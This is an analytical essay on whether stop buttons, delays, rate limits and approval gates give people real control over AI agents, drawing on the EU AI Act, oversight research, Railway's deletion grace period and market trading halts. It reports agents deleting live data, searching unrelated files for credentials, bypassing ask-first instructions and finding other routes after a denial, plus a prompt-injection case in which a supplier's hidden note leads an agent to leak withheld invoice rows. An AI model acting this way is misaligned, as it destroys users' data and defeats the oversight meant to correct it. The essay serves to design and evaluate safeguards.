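Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 policies, many of which let officials use an algorithm on condition that a person checks it or can overrule it. Green concluded that people can't perform the checks these policies rely on. Most of the evidence comes from research on people who decide individual cases with an algorithm's advice, for example in court. They don't have to keep up with a machine, so the evidence is about whether people recognise errors, not whether they can act fast enough. It is consistent with the trace experiments, in which people had minutes and still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers.

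Article 14 addresses this problem only weakly. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but knowing about a bias doesn't necessarily remove it. The programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed most of the silent defects despite a warning.

People also fail to intervene when they have noticed a problem. Airline pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if the approach is unstable, for instance if the aircraft is too fast. Perez cites a Flight Safety Foundation report which found that they go around in only about 3% of such cases. These pilots are trained, are paying attention and have clear authority to act. Most unstable approaches end in a safe landing, which presumably makes the next crew more willing to continue. A person who has watched an agent recover from several odd-looking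 steps may well let it continue too.

A human watcher who can stop an agent about half the time is still useful if there is no other way to stop it, but no safety case should depend on the watcher alone.

### Whether the button passes for control

Companies use stop buttons as reassurance. In a notice about a panel discussion, the Social Science Research Council says that companies building agents tend to present approval requests and a pause button as enough to keep the user in charge. Supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act expect it to widen the use of agents. In the statement from Lieu's office, Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, predicts that developers who can shut down their agents will "ship faster, deploy into higher-stakes markets". That would be reasonable if shutting agents down prevented the harms that matter in those markets, but the button increases the risk if a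 bank lets an agent make instant payments because somebody can press stop.

Green's main objection is that the policies promise a human check that doesn't work, and so lend legitimacy to algorithms that governments perhaps shouldn't use at all. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would instead require it to show evidence that the planned oversight works.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price, in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), trace the mistake to an assumption that adding a person to a machine combines the strengths of both, and argue that it can combine their worst weaknesses. They want lawmakers to decide what the person is for before requiring one. The person might, for example, correct errors, act as a backup in an emergency, justify decisions, protect the dignity of those affected or be accountable. A stop button suits the emergency backup. It is a poor tool for correcting errors, because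 it cannot replace a wrong price with the right one, and it does not help a rejected applicant who wants somebody to listen.

A building can meet a requirement for stop buttons without anyone benefiting from them. Perez recounts that Washington's transit authority fitted its escalators with stop buttons but avoided publicising them because it feared pranks. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider.

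On paper, the AI Act requires more than a stop button. Being able to stop the system is one of five abilities it lists for human overseers, and the oversight measures must suit the system's risk and autonomy. The Act's explanatory introduction adds that a system should have built-in operational constraints that it can't override. For an agent, such a constraint might be a credential that can't delete storage volumes. The provider must also assess the oversight measures in its technical documentation and describe them in the instructions for use.

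In practice, whether the duty gives real control depends on what someone checks. Providers prepare these documents before the system goes on sale, and in most of the listed high-risk areas they assess their own compliance. A demonstration can easily confirm that a button exists and halts the agent. Finding out whether an ordinary employee would press it in time takes an experiment, which the wording of Article 14 does not require.

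The two legal analyses of the Act differ in how much they expect from it. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and stable risks, and that its approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents meant to work largely without people. Nannini and colleagues think the Act already covers agents in principle and set out how a provider could comply. They say the provider should first list all of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, and should enforce limits on the agent's permissions outside the language model. They conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace can't currently meet the Act's requirements.

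These views are more compatible than they sound. If people can't oversee a certain kind of agent, the Act may be a poor guide to making it safe but still a good reason not to sell it for high-risk uses. The inventory would also expose the problem with the deletion run. Once "delete a storage volume" is on the list, the provider has to explain how a person could oversee that action, and a stop button isn't a convincing answer.

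### Whether the watcher gets the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the technology and its makers. Crootof, Kaminski and Price use "liability sponge", an earlier term from Elish and Tim Hwang, and point out that designers have an incentive to keep a person in the loop even if that person can't act effectively.

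The crash in Tempe partly supports this. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber, whose design and staffing decisions had contributed to the crash. But the driver had some control, since an attentive driver would have had time to prevent it. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury held the manufacturer a third responsible, so a person at the controls doesn't always take all the blame. The watcher in the deletion run would be a much clearer case for Elish's concept, because they lacked what Sterz and colleagues call causal power.

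The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers. An employee who watches an agent for a company is neither, so the Act itself doesn't direct blame at them. It also requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employee who misses an error while watching six agents after an hour of training could point to that duty. A self-employed watcher has less protection because they are also the deployer. The watcher can still be blamed under other rules by employers, civil courts and prosecutors, and a record showing that they had a stop button and didn't press it would count against them.

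*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) proposes sharing the responsibility more widely. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, it identifies four components of effective oversight: knowing what the agent can do, seeing what it does, having meaningful control over it, and intervening in time. The watcher can only partly supply these, because builders decide what the agent displays and which controls it has, and deployers decide the watcher's training and workload. A law that required only a stop button would cover part of one component.

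### What a stop duty can settle

A legal duty to provide a stop button can also settle in advance who may use it. Knight Capital's staff had no guidance on who could act while the faulty orders went out. The AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to someone with the authority for it, and that person shouldn't need to ask permission to stop an agent that is sending out rejections.

Perez considers this far from enough, arguing that a law about stopping must answer four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. Perez finds that the Act deals mainly with the first and leaves open who may order a halt. This criticism seems too harsh when one company runs the agent by itself, because the duty to assign someone with authority largely settles who may stop it. It is fair when the agent depends on several companies. For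 example, the overseer can halt the recruitment agent but has no power over the mail service that holds its queued rejections.

The duty to make a system stoppable can also fall on a company that is badly placed to fulfil it. If a firm puts its own name on a high-risk system or changes it substantially, the Act makes that firm the provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model. It has to give the new provider information and technical access, but the Act ties this help to proving compliance and doesn't mention emergencies.

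The deployer judges for itself whether the evidence gives it reason to see a risk, using instructions that the provider wrote. People outside both companies have little influence. An applicant who knows that the agent has misread her degree can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the decision and can complain to the authority, which must take the complaint into account. But she can't stop the system herself, as any passer-by can stop an escalator. Perez accepts that a person contesting one decision usually needs that decision reconsidered, not the whole system stopped. But fifty complaints about foreign degrees in one day would be good evidence for stopping it, and the Act doesn't specify when complaints should lead to a suspension.

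Perez wants legislators to require every company that controls part of an agent's operation to maintain a way to stop that part. The companies would also have to agree before deployment on a joint plan for stopping the whole agent. Perez also wants backup measures in case the stop fails. Stopping an agent can also cause harm, which few of these laws address. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure.

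### The rule for machines

ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires that a single human action start the stop and that the stop override all other functions. It allows an emergency stop to supplement guards and other protective measures but not to replace them, so a factory can't use a stop button as a reason to remove the guard from a saw.

EU machinery law has the same rule, with an exception that suits fast agents well. A machine doesn't need an emergency stop if the device wouldn't reduce the risk, for instance because it wouldn't shorten the stopping time. The manufacturer then has to control the danger in some other way. This seems a better model for agents than the wording of Article 14(4)(e) alone, because it makes the duty to provide a button depend on whether the button would reduce the harm.

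The exception shouldn't excuse leaving out the stop button, though, because most agents can do both fast and slow harm. An agent that could delete a database in two seconds might also spend an hour sending wrong invoices, and a person with a stop button could interrupt the invoices.

### The version of the argument that survives

The argument against stop duties doesn't hold for all of them. A working stop button limits harm that builds up over time, and a duty to suspend the agent prevents later runs from repeating that harm. The people monitoring an agent notice some errors, and they aren't always blamed when something goes wrong.

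If an agent's permissions let it do serious harm faster than its overseer can intervene, the stop button gives no control over that harm. In that case, a regulator should give the provider no credit for the button, and a court shouldn't blame the overseer for failing to use it.

Regulators could apply this without new legislation if the standard on human oversight required measured times. For each serious harm in the inventory that Nannini and colleagues recommend, the provider would state how quickly the agent could cause it and how long typical overseers took to stop the agent in a test. The results would include overseers who never noticed the problem. The recruitment agent might pass, since a company can withdraw three mistaken rejections and apologize. An agent allowed to delete storage volumes would fail, and its provider would have to remove that permission, delay deletions or require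 a person's approval for them.

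## Does slowing agents down give people time to intervene?

Slowing an agent, or delaying the effects of its actions, gives people more time to intervene before harm occurs, without requiring them to react faster. No one can stop an agent that deletes a storage volume in two seconds, but a person with a stop button would have plenty of time if the deletion took effect ten minutes after the command.

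Designers can try to give people time to intervene by using a delay, a rate limit or a grace period. A delay holds an action back for a set time after the agent requests it. A rate limit caps how many actions the agent may take in a given time. A grace period lets the action take effect at once but keeps it reversible for a while, like the bin on a computer desktop. The table applies each to the two invented runs, with a watcher who intervenes after the usual 25 seconds.

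| Device | Deleting the volume | Sending 300 wrong notices |
|---|---|---|
| None | Data lost | 3 go out |
| Ten-minute delay | Nothing happens | None go out |
| Cap of one action a minute | Data lost | 1 goes out |
| 48-hour grace period | Outage, then the data comes back | 3 go out, since nobody can recall an e-mail |

The delay works best in both runs, provided that stopping the agent also cancels any pending actions. But nobody notices a deletion waiting in a queue unless they check the queue or receive a message about it, whereas during the grace period the website has already lost its database, and customers' complaints alert people to the problem.

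*A Design Space for Intelligent Agents in Mixed-Initiative Visual Analytics* (2025), which classifies software that analyses data together with people, lists delays of a fixed length, delays that depend on some measurement, and delays that last until another party acknowledges the action. If that party is a person, the delay is an approval gate.

### Capping the rate

In the alleged Claude Code accident, a script deleted about 48,000 live files in 103 seconds, or roughly 466 a second. For harm that accumulates steadily,

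loss = rate × response time

so a person who takes 60 seconds to stop the script loses about 28,000 files. With a cap of one file a second, the same person loses 60.

A cap that low would greatly slow legitimate work. The script was supposed to delete 7,332 files from an old test copy, which took it about 14 seconds. At one file a second, this would take just over two hours. At ten a second, it would take 12 minutes, but the script would delete 600 live files before a watcher who needed 60 seconds could stop it.

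The cap also has to apply to the number of files deleted, the number of recipients or the amount of money, rather than the number of tool calls. The agent had written a script that it could start with a single tool call, so a limit on tool calls would have made no difference. Similarly, an agent that may send only one e-mail a minute could address that e-mail to all 300 customers. The file system, the mail service or the bank should enforce the cap, so that the agent can't get round it by doing more in each call.

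Capping an agent's action rate gives people no extra time to stop harm done in a single action. If an agent can take at most r actions a second, its nth harmful action comes at least (n − 1) / r seconds after its first. An agent limited to deleting one file a second deletes the hundredth at least 99 seconds after the first. But however low the cap is, it adds no time before the first harmful action, so an agent limited to one command a day can still delete the database with that command.

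Slowing the agent between calls can help if it does something suspicious before a harmful call, as the PocketOS agent did when it searched an unrelated file for credentials. If the search came two calls before the deletion and the agent had to wait 30 seconds between calls, an attentive watcher would have a minute to intervene.

### Choosing the length of a delay

A delay has to outlast the gap between one look and the next. Consider a reviewer who checks the list of pending actions every 30 minutes and needs 2 minutes to decide about one and cancel it. With a ten-minute delay, the reviewer has to look within the first eight minutes. If harmful actions arrive at random moments,

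chance of a timely look = (delay − time to decide) / time between looks

which is (10 − 2) / 30, or 27%. A delay of 32 minutes gives (32 − 2) / 30, or certainty.

If the reviewer then has a 70% chance of recognising the problem, the ten-minute delay prevents 19% of harmful actions and the 32-minute delay prevents 70%. A delay of a week would also prevent 70%, since a reviewer who has already passed an action is unlikely to examine it again.

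The delay should be based on the longest realistic gap between a reviewer's checks. Someone who checks every half hour during the day doesn't check overnight. A company that closes at six on Friday evening and reopens at eight on Monday morning leaves a gap of 62 hours, so a 48-hour delay could run out before anybody saw the request. Alerting the reviewer is usually better than lengthening the delay. If an alert reliably brought the reviewer to the screen within five minutes, a seven-minute delay would be enough.

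### Railway's 48-hour window

Another Railway customer, besides PocketOS, found that the 48-hour grace period covered only deletions made by hand in the dashboard. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum, the customer asked Railway to restore a volume deleted eleven days earlier, on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletions requested by software had no grace period. The delay therefore didn't apply to software, which acts faster than people.

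Railway's *Changelog #0288* (1 May 2026) announced that the 48-hour delay would also apply to requests from software, explaining: "A human hesitates before a bad command. An agent calls the next tool." Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays deleting a volume's backups.

Abdelwahab's simplified extract from the program shows that when a deletion request arrives, Railway's software works out when the deletion is due and marks the volume accordingly. According to another forum thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, Railway e-mails the workspace's administrators a restoration link that cancels the deletion when used. Until then the volume is frozen, so nobody can open it or copy data from it. The e-mail is at least as important as the 48-hour delay, because somebody other than the agent learns from it that a deletion is pending.

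Better models can't replace this kind of change, according to *Revisable by Design* (2026), a theoretical paper about changing an agent's instructions while it works. It divides actions into those that change nothing, those with an exact inverse, those that can only be compensated for at a loss, and those that can be neither reversed nor compensated for. Once an agent has taken an action of the last two kinds, no planning or prompting can avoid the loss. If 95% of actions are freely reversible, a run of 200 will include, on average, at least ten that carry such a loss. The only way to reduce that number is to change the tools, for example by making actions reversible by default. Railway did this for volume deletions, although they can be undone for only two days.

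There is little public evidence that customers use the 48 hours. More forum posts describe confusion than rescues. In the thread about attaching and detaching, the customer had tried both on a frozen volume and couldn't reach the data. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon saw a volume still listed after a delete command, concluded that the command had failed and kept repeating it. But customers who click the link and get their data back have little reason to post about it, so successes are probably underrepresented on the forum.

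Agents can make meirelon's mistake too, and it would do more damage with other actions. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) studies agents that repeat an action because they can't see that it has already worked. In one of its simulated services, a sent message takes up to two minutes to appear in the Sent folder. One version of the instructions tells the agent to allow for such delays before it concludes that something doesn't exist. If a bank held an agent's payments without showing them as pending, the agent might submit each one twice.

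### Five seconds in the futures market

Stock and futures exchanges have much longer experience of deliberate pauses. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Some of the selling came from an investment manager's program that was selling 75,000 E-mini S&P 500 futures, contracts that track the main US share index. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that these futures fell 5% in four and a half minutes.

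At 2:45:28 p.m. New York time, CME Group's exchange automatically paused trading in the future for five seconds. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010) explains that the exchange suspends trading if stop orders would cause trades outside a permitted price range. Many traders leave these orders, which sell automatically once the price drops to a chosen level, and each sale can push the price down to the next trader's level. During a pause, people and programs can still enter, change and cancel orders, but no trades take place. The price stopped falling after the pause and soon began to rise.

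CME Group (2010) says the pause let traders supply the orders that the market lacked. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports it, since the future hit its low for the day just as the pause began. FIA, the futures industry's trade body, reports that regulators found the gap between buying and selling prices soon returned to normal, but at first far fewer orders than before were waiting in the market. The large seller's program kept selling until 2:51, so the pause worked by giving buyers time to come in rather than by stopping the seller.

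The five-second pause was far shorter than the 25 seconds that the watcher in the earlier example needs. A trader who was already prepared to act could have cancelled an order in that time, but most of the response probably came from other programs. Drum (2010), a journalist, wrote that "This stuff isn't even happening at human speeds anymore." The pause is good evidence that a short interruption can break a chain reaction among machines, but it only weakly supports the claim that it gives people time to think.

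Individual shares kept falling after the future's price had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10, but orders moved to other exchanges that hadn't slowed it, and 104 seconds later Accenture traded at one cent. The regulators' joint report, CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), counts more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% away from their values moments earlier. Nasdaq announced that it would cancel trades that far from the market price, which in effect gave people time to reverse trades after they had happened.

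### Limit-up, limit-down

According to the SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019), exchanges responded with a trial of trading pauses for single stocks, and in 2011 proposed replacing it with a system for the whole market called limit-up, limit-down (LULD). Under the rules described in the LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026), a large company's share that has averaged $25 over the past five minutes normally can't trade below $23.75 or above $26.25, which is 5% either way. If the best offer to sell drops to the lower limit, or the best bid rises to the upper one, a 15-second countdown begins. If nobody fills or cancels the order in that time, trading in the share stops for five minutes.

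In 2025 the countdown began 97,195 times and led to 10,763 five-minute pauses (11.1%). Nearly nine in ten disturbances therefore ended within 15 seconds, and trading paused long enough for people to intervene only in the rest. Some of the short disturbances would have ended without any rule. An agent's designer could copy this arrangement by automatically holding any unusual action for a short time, and holding it longer only if other software can't resolve the problem.

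The measured benefits are modest. Hughes, Ritter and Zhang, in *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan and Extraordinary Transitory Volatility*, found that large, short-lived price swings were rarer under these rules than in an earlier period with no limits on individual shares. They also found some evidence that the rules worked better than the single-stock pauses, but the result depended on the method. A comparison over time can't rule out that markets had become calmer for other reasons. The MWCB Working Group, an industry group that reviewed the 15-minute market-wide halts of March 2020, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm.

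Some people think trading halts can do harm. *Critical Market Crashes* reports the objection that traders rush to sell when they expect a halt, and adds that in 1987 some of the countries with the strictest halts had the largest losses. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports conflicting research on price limits, with some studies finding that a limit calms trading and others that it attracts trading. The equivalent in AI would be an agent that packs more into each action because it has few left.

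### Time locks and held payments

Some blockchain projects delay changes to their own rules. At Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, token holders vote on changes to its programs. An approved change waits two days in a "time lock" so that users can object or withdraw their money before it takes effect. In July 2024, a group of large holders narrowly won a vote to move tokens worth about $24 million into a vault it had designed. After protests, the group agreed to cancel the change before it took effect. People were able to use the delay because the dispute was already public.

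Compound fared much worse in September 2021, when an update containing a programming error got through both the vote and the wait. The service began paying some users far too many tokens, putting about $80 million at risk. No administrator could switch off the payments, and a correction had to go through the same vote and wait, which took about a week. The delay had not helped anyone recognise the error, and it then prolonged the damage.

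Banks slow down only the payments they suspect. Since October 2024, a British bank with reasonable grounds to suspect fraud may hold an outgoing payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual while it contacts the customer or the police. The bank has to tell the customer about the delay and cover any interest or charges that result. Most payments still go through at normal speed, so the delays cause little disruption. But a customer who trusts the fraudster may insist that the payment is genuine, in which case the delay doesn't prevent the fraud.

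### Slowing AI agents on purpose

The idea of deliberately slowing agents has only recently reached software development. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (Reichel, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes speed (output per unit of time) from pace (how that speed is distributed over time). An agent can work fast and still pause when a person's judgement would change the result. In the paper's example, an agent chooses a software component and builds everything else on it. A reviewer who dislikes the choice at the end has to throw much of the work away. If the agent had paused straight after choosing, the reviewer could have rejected the component with little work lost. Pausing too early can also be wasteful, because the reviewer may not yet know enough to decide.

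Reichel and colleagues recommend slowing only some work, because they accept that people can monitor some tasks while they continue and review others afterwards. Their proposal draws on 20 sources about slow software development, most of which assume that people write the code. They plan to study how much attention, time and rework slowing agents down requires, but they haven't yet measured any of these.

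*SPOQ* (2026), a system in which several agents write software together, uses limits mainly to control spending. One runaway agent cost about $15 before anyone detected it, and the paper estimates that ten or more could cost over $100 an hour. It recommends a limit of 10,000 output tokens for an ordinary task, with a warning at 80%, a slowdown at 90% and a halt at 100%. At Claude's median speed in the logs of Zhu and colleagues, an agent would write the 1,000 tokens between the warning and the slowdown in 21 seconds. If the slowdown cut its speed to a tenth (an assumption), the last 1,000 would take another 214 seconds. Someone who saw the warning would have almost four minutes to act before the automatic halt. This limits a runaway bill, but a delete command takes only a few dozen tokens, so an agent could issue one before anyone intervened.

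*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends graduated responses that let operators slow or pause an agent before isolating it or shutting it down, depending on how serious the problem is. Slowing the agent first would suit ambiguous signs of a problem, since a mistaken slowdown does much less harm than a mistaken shutdown.

Existing figures allow a rough estimate of how much delays would slow an agent. An agent makes one irreversible call about every 50 minutes, by the earlier estimate. If it waited ten minutes before each of those, its work would take 20% longer. It makes a call of some kind every 24 seconds, so a ten-minute wait before every call would make it about 26 times slower. The slowdown is therefore tolerable only if somebody can pick out the few actions that need a delay. The agent could do other work while it waits, but it might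 then build on an action that the reviewer later cancels.

### Whether the delays last

The most basic objection to delays is that they achieve nothing if nobody is paying attention. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026), a paper on training robots from human corrections, models a distracted supervisor as one who responds only to critical errors or doesn't respond at all. In the earlier calculation, a reviewer who looked every four hours instead of every 30 minutes would make a timely check during a 32-minute delay only one time in eight. This is a good reason to send an alert with every delay, and to prefer a grace period where the harm will become obvious on its own. A company also shouldn't claim that a delay helps until it has measured how often people look.

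Competition is a harder objection to answer, because a company that removes its delays finishes sooner. According to two of the sources that Reichel and colleagues reviewed, fast development is sometimes necessary to compete. The pressure to remove delays is weaker if they cover only irreversible actions, as the 20% estimate suggests, and weaker still if everyone has to observe them. When only the New York Stock Exchange slowed down in 2010, trading in Accenture moved elsewhere. Limit-up, limit-down applies on every US stock exchange, so none of them can attract business by ignoring it. No such rule exists for agents. Railway's grace period covers all its customers, but a customer who couldn't tolerate it could move to another host.

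Users also switch off safeguards that annoy them. China suspended its market-wide trading halt in January 2016, in its first week of use, after it had closed the stock market early twice. Roboflow, which provides tools for training image-recognition models, now keeps deleted projects for 30 days, but its *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* says that users can also empty the trash right away. If an agent had permission to do that, people might have only the time between two commands to intervene. By contrast, Railway's support bot says in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that nobody, including Railway's staff, can shorten the 48 hours.

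Users can't switch off a fixed window in a hurry, but they have to put up with the problems it causes. In *Volume stuck in deletion grace period blocking new deployments*, a Railway customer couldn't reinstall a service because the deleted volume still counted towards a storage limit, and asked how to force the deletion. Railway could keep the window and avoid this problem by not counting deleted volumes. US exchanges similarly kept limit-up, limit-down but adjusted it after they found that it was causing unnecessary pauses. Hughes found in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the "Limit Up-Limit Down" Pilot Plan* that a better way of setting each share's first reference price cut the number of pauses by more than 75%.

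Slowing an agent down is harmful when it is defending against an attack. An agent that finds an intruder in a company's systems shouldn't wait ten minutes before it blocks the intruder's account. The usual answer is to delay only the actions that can't be undone or, as Abdelwahab writes, to "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The agent can block the account immediately because an administrator can unblock it, but it has to wait before deleting the account. Similarly, if an agent finds customer records on a public web page, it can hide the page immediately and leave the deletion for later.

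This answer works only if somebody has built the fast, reversible action in advance. In 2021, Compound delayed every change but had no way to pause the faulty payments, so the payments continued until the correction took effect.

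## Which actions should wait for approval, and do approvals catch errors?

When a delay expires, the action takes effect even if nobody has looked at it. An approval gate instead makes the agent wait for a person's consent before acting, even if that takes all weekend.

In the invented deletion run, the half-attentive watcher had a 50% chance of looking, a 60% chance of recognising the problem and a 5% chance of being quick enough, or 1.5% overall. A gate in front of the delete command holds it until the person responds, however long they take. The chances of looking and of being quick enough rise to 100%, so the overall chance becomes the 60% chance that they recognise the problem. That figure assumes they read the request before clicking, which a gate can't guarantee.

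### Reversibility, reach and cost

Agents take too many actions for a person to approve them all, so someone has to decide which ones wait. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible (such as payments), or unusual (such as opening a database unrelated to the task). Users can add their own limits, for instance on purchases above a certain amount.

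In practice, designers can ask whether someone could undo the action, how many people or systems it would reach, and what a mistake would cost:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Reach | Cost of a mistake | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit a project file | Yes, from the version history | One project | Minutes of work | No |
| Move an internal meeting | Yes | A few colleagues | Annoyance | No |
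| Send renewal notices | No | 300 customers | Refunds and apologies | Yes |
| Delete a storage volume | Perhaps | Every customer | The company's data | Yes |

Dayos, a company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, scored each type of request in a similar way. According to its case study in the framework, the agent resolves 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer checks a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer must approve the repair. The agent doesn't handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos also asked whether a person could realistically review each step, which matters because requiring approval achieves little if the reviewer can't tell a good request from a bad one.

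### Harmless-looking calls

Approval rules usually sort actions by the type of call, but the harm depends on what the call does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports about agents and files, gives the example of the command "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. The alleged loss of 48,000 files happened similarly. The agent deleted them by running a script it had written, so requiring approval for delete commands wouldn't have helped.

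The same command can also be harmless or harmful depending on its target. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

Sometimes the problem lies in a step before the one awaiting approval. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that the file contains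 the rows the user wanted to withhold.

Sorting tools by their consequences is more informative than sorting them by name, but it's harder to automate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, used a language model to label tools by what they could do, such as spend, send or delete. Its labels exactly matched the human ones for 69 of 100 tools it hadn't seen before. Yan deliberately included ambiguous tools, so the score for ordinary ones might be higher. But the model saw only each tool's description, and you can't tell from the description of a shell what a particular command will delete.

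### Instructions and enforced gates

The simplest gate is an instruction telling the agent to ask before it deletes anything. The agents in the PocketOS and Summer Yue incidents both had such instructions. Nannini and colleagues argue that such an instruction is not a security control, because the model may not follow it. An agent that summarises e-mails should instead have access only to a function for reading them. IMDA similarly recommends enforcing approval at the system level where possible.

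An approval gate is stronger when it is built into the program that runs the model, as Claude Code's permission prompts are, because the model can't skip it by failing to follow an instruction. But the person sees only the tool call, which may be a hard-to-read script or an identifier.

The service that carries out the action can enforce the gate more reliably. If Railway had held the PocketOS deletion until a person confirmed it in the dashboard, it wouldn't have mattered which token the agent had found or how it had written the request. This also helps after a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that agents are designed to look for another way when someone denies them permission. Any other way of deleting the volume would have led to the same gate. The gate works only if the agent doesn't have the login that the person uses to confirm.

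The approval also has to apply to the exact action the person saw. In Hossain and colleagues' system, changing the attachment or recipient after the review triggers a new check. Letting an unanswered request go ahead after, say, ten minutes would only delay the action, and IMDA advises refusing it instead.

### When it is worth asking

Asking for approval is worthwhile when

chance of harm × cost of the harm × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of asking

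Suppose one request in 2,000 is harmful, the reviewer catches half of the harmful ones, and each review takes 20 seconds of a person's time, which costs 33 cents at $60 an hour. Reviewing a deletion that could cost $100,000 prevents an expected loss of $25 (1/2,000 × $100,000 × 0.5), so the agent should ask. Reviewing an edit that would take an hour to repair prevents an expected loss of 1.5 cents, so the agent should go ahead without asking. Under these assumptions, review is worthwhile when the potential harm exceeds about $1,300, or about $13,000 if the reviewer catches only 5% of harmful requests.

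The rule only compares asking for approval with letting the action run, so it doesn't show that approval is enough. The reviewer in this example still misses half of the harmful deletions, which leaves an expected loss of $25 per deletion request. A company that can't accept this loss has to delay deletions or keep the agent from handling them, as Dayos does with its riskiest requests.

Asking for approval has drawbacks beyond the 20 seconds it takes. Reviewers sometimes refuse harmless actions, and each additional request may make them less careful with other requests.

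### Two thousand requests in ten days

A developer who answers 200 approval prompts a day, at 20 seconds each, spends 67 minutes a day on them. Over ten working days, that adds up to 2,000 prompts and just over 11 hours. If one request in 2,000 is harmful, the developer sees an average of one harmful request in that time and has a 37% chance of seeing none.

Someone who approved every request without reading it would be right 1,999 times out of 2,000. Their results would match a perfect reviewer's until the harmful request came. Even a reviewer who catches half of the harmful requests prevents one harm every 20 working days, and the reviewing takes 22 hours.

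The developer would have far less to review if the agent asked only about irreversible actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of tool calls appeared irreversible. If that rate applied to these prompts, 16 of the 2,000 would remain, and the developer could spend two minutes on each and need only 32 minutes over ten days. If the sorting put the harmful request among the 16, the developer would also be far less surprised to see it.

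### How often people approve

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, summarises earlier research on permission prompts and warnings. Showing people a request doesn't ensure that they understand it, and they pay less attention to warnings they see repeatedly. With agents, this loss of attention is known as approval fatigue.

The best-known figures come from Anthropic, which has been replacing Claude Code's permission prompts with an automatic check. The check has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. Anthropic first reported that users accept 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, from the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, treats the 93% as an admission that human approval doesn't work as designed. But a high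 acceptance rate isn't enough to show that, because even a perfect reviewer would accept 99.95% of requests if one in 2,000 were harmful. Testing whether approvals catch errors requires measuring how often people accept harmful requests.

Other company figures are better evidence of fatigue because they show people avoiding the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have switched permission checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some shell commands run without asking. Many of these rules cover a whole scripting language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, though a plan is easier to form an opinion about than a shell command.

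Such habits contribute to real damage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, user review played a part in 105 of the 290 reports. Users had switched to automatic approval in 80 reports, and in 31 the prompt hadn't told them enough to decide. (Some reports evidently fall into both groups.)

As described earlier, experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic adds that part of this shift may come from users changing a default that never suited them. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. In that case, a program that used past approvals to decide which prompts to skip would be learning from approvals that users gave without thinking.

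### Do reviewers reject harmful requests?

Anthropic also ran the largest experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and didn't tell them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of these commands when they appeared early in a session and about 5% when they appeared after 50 or more prompts.

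At those rates, the developer would catch 17% of harmful requests in the first 50 prompts of a 200-prompt day and 5% in the rest. That averages 8%, or one catch every 125 working days. This may be too pessimistic, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automatic check does better. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and the sample is much larger than in any of the other studies.

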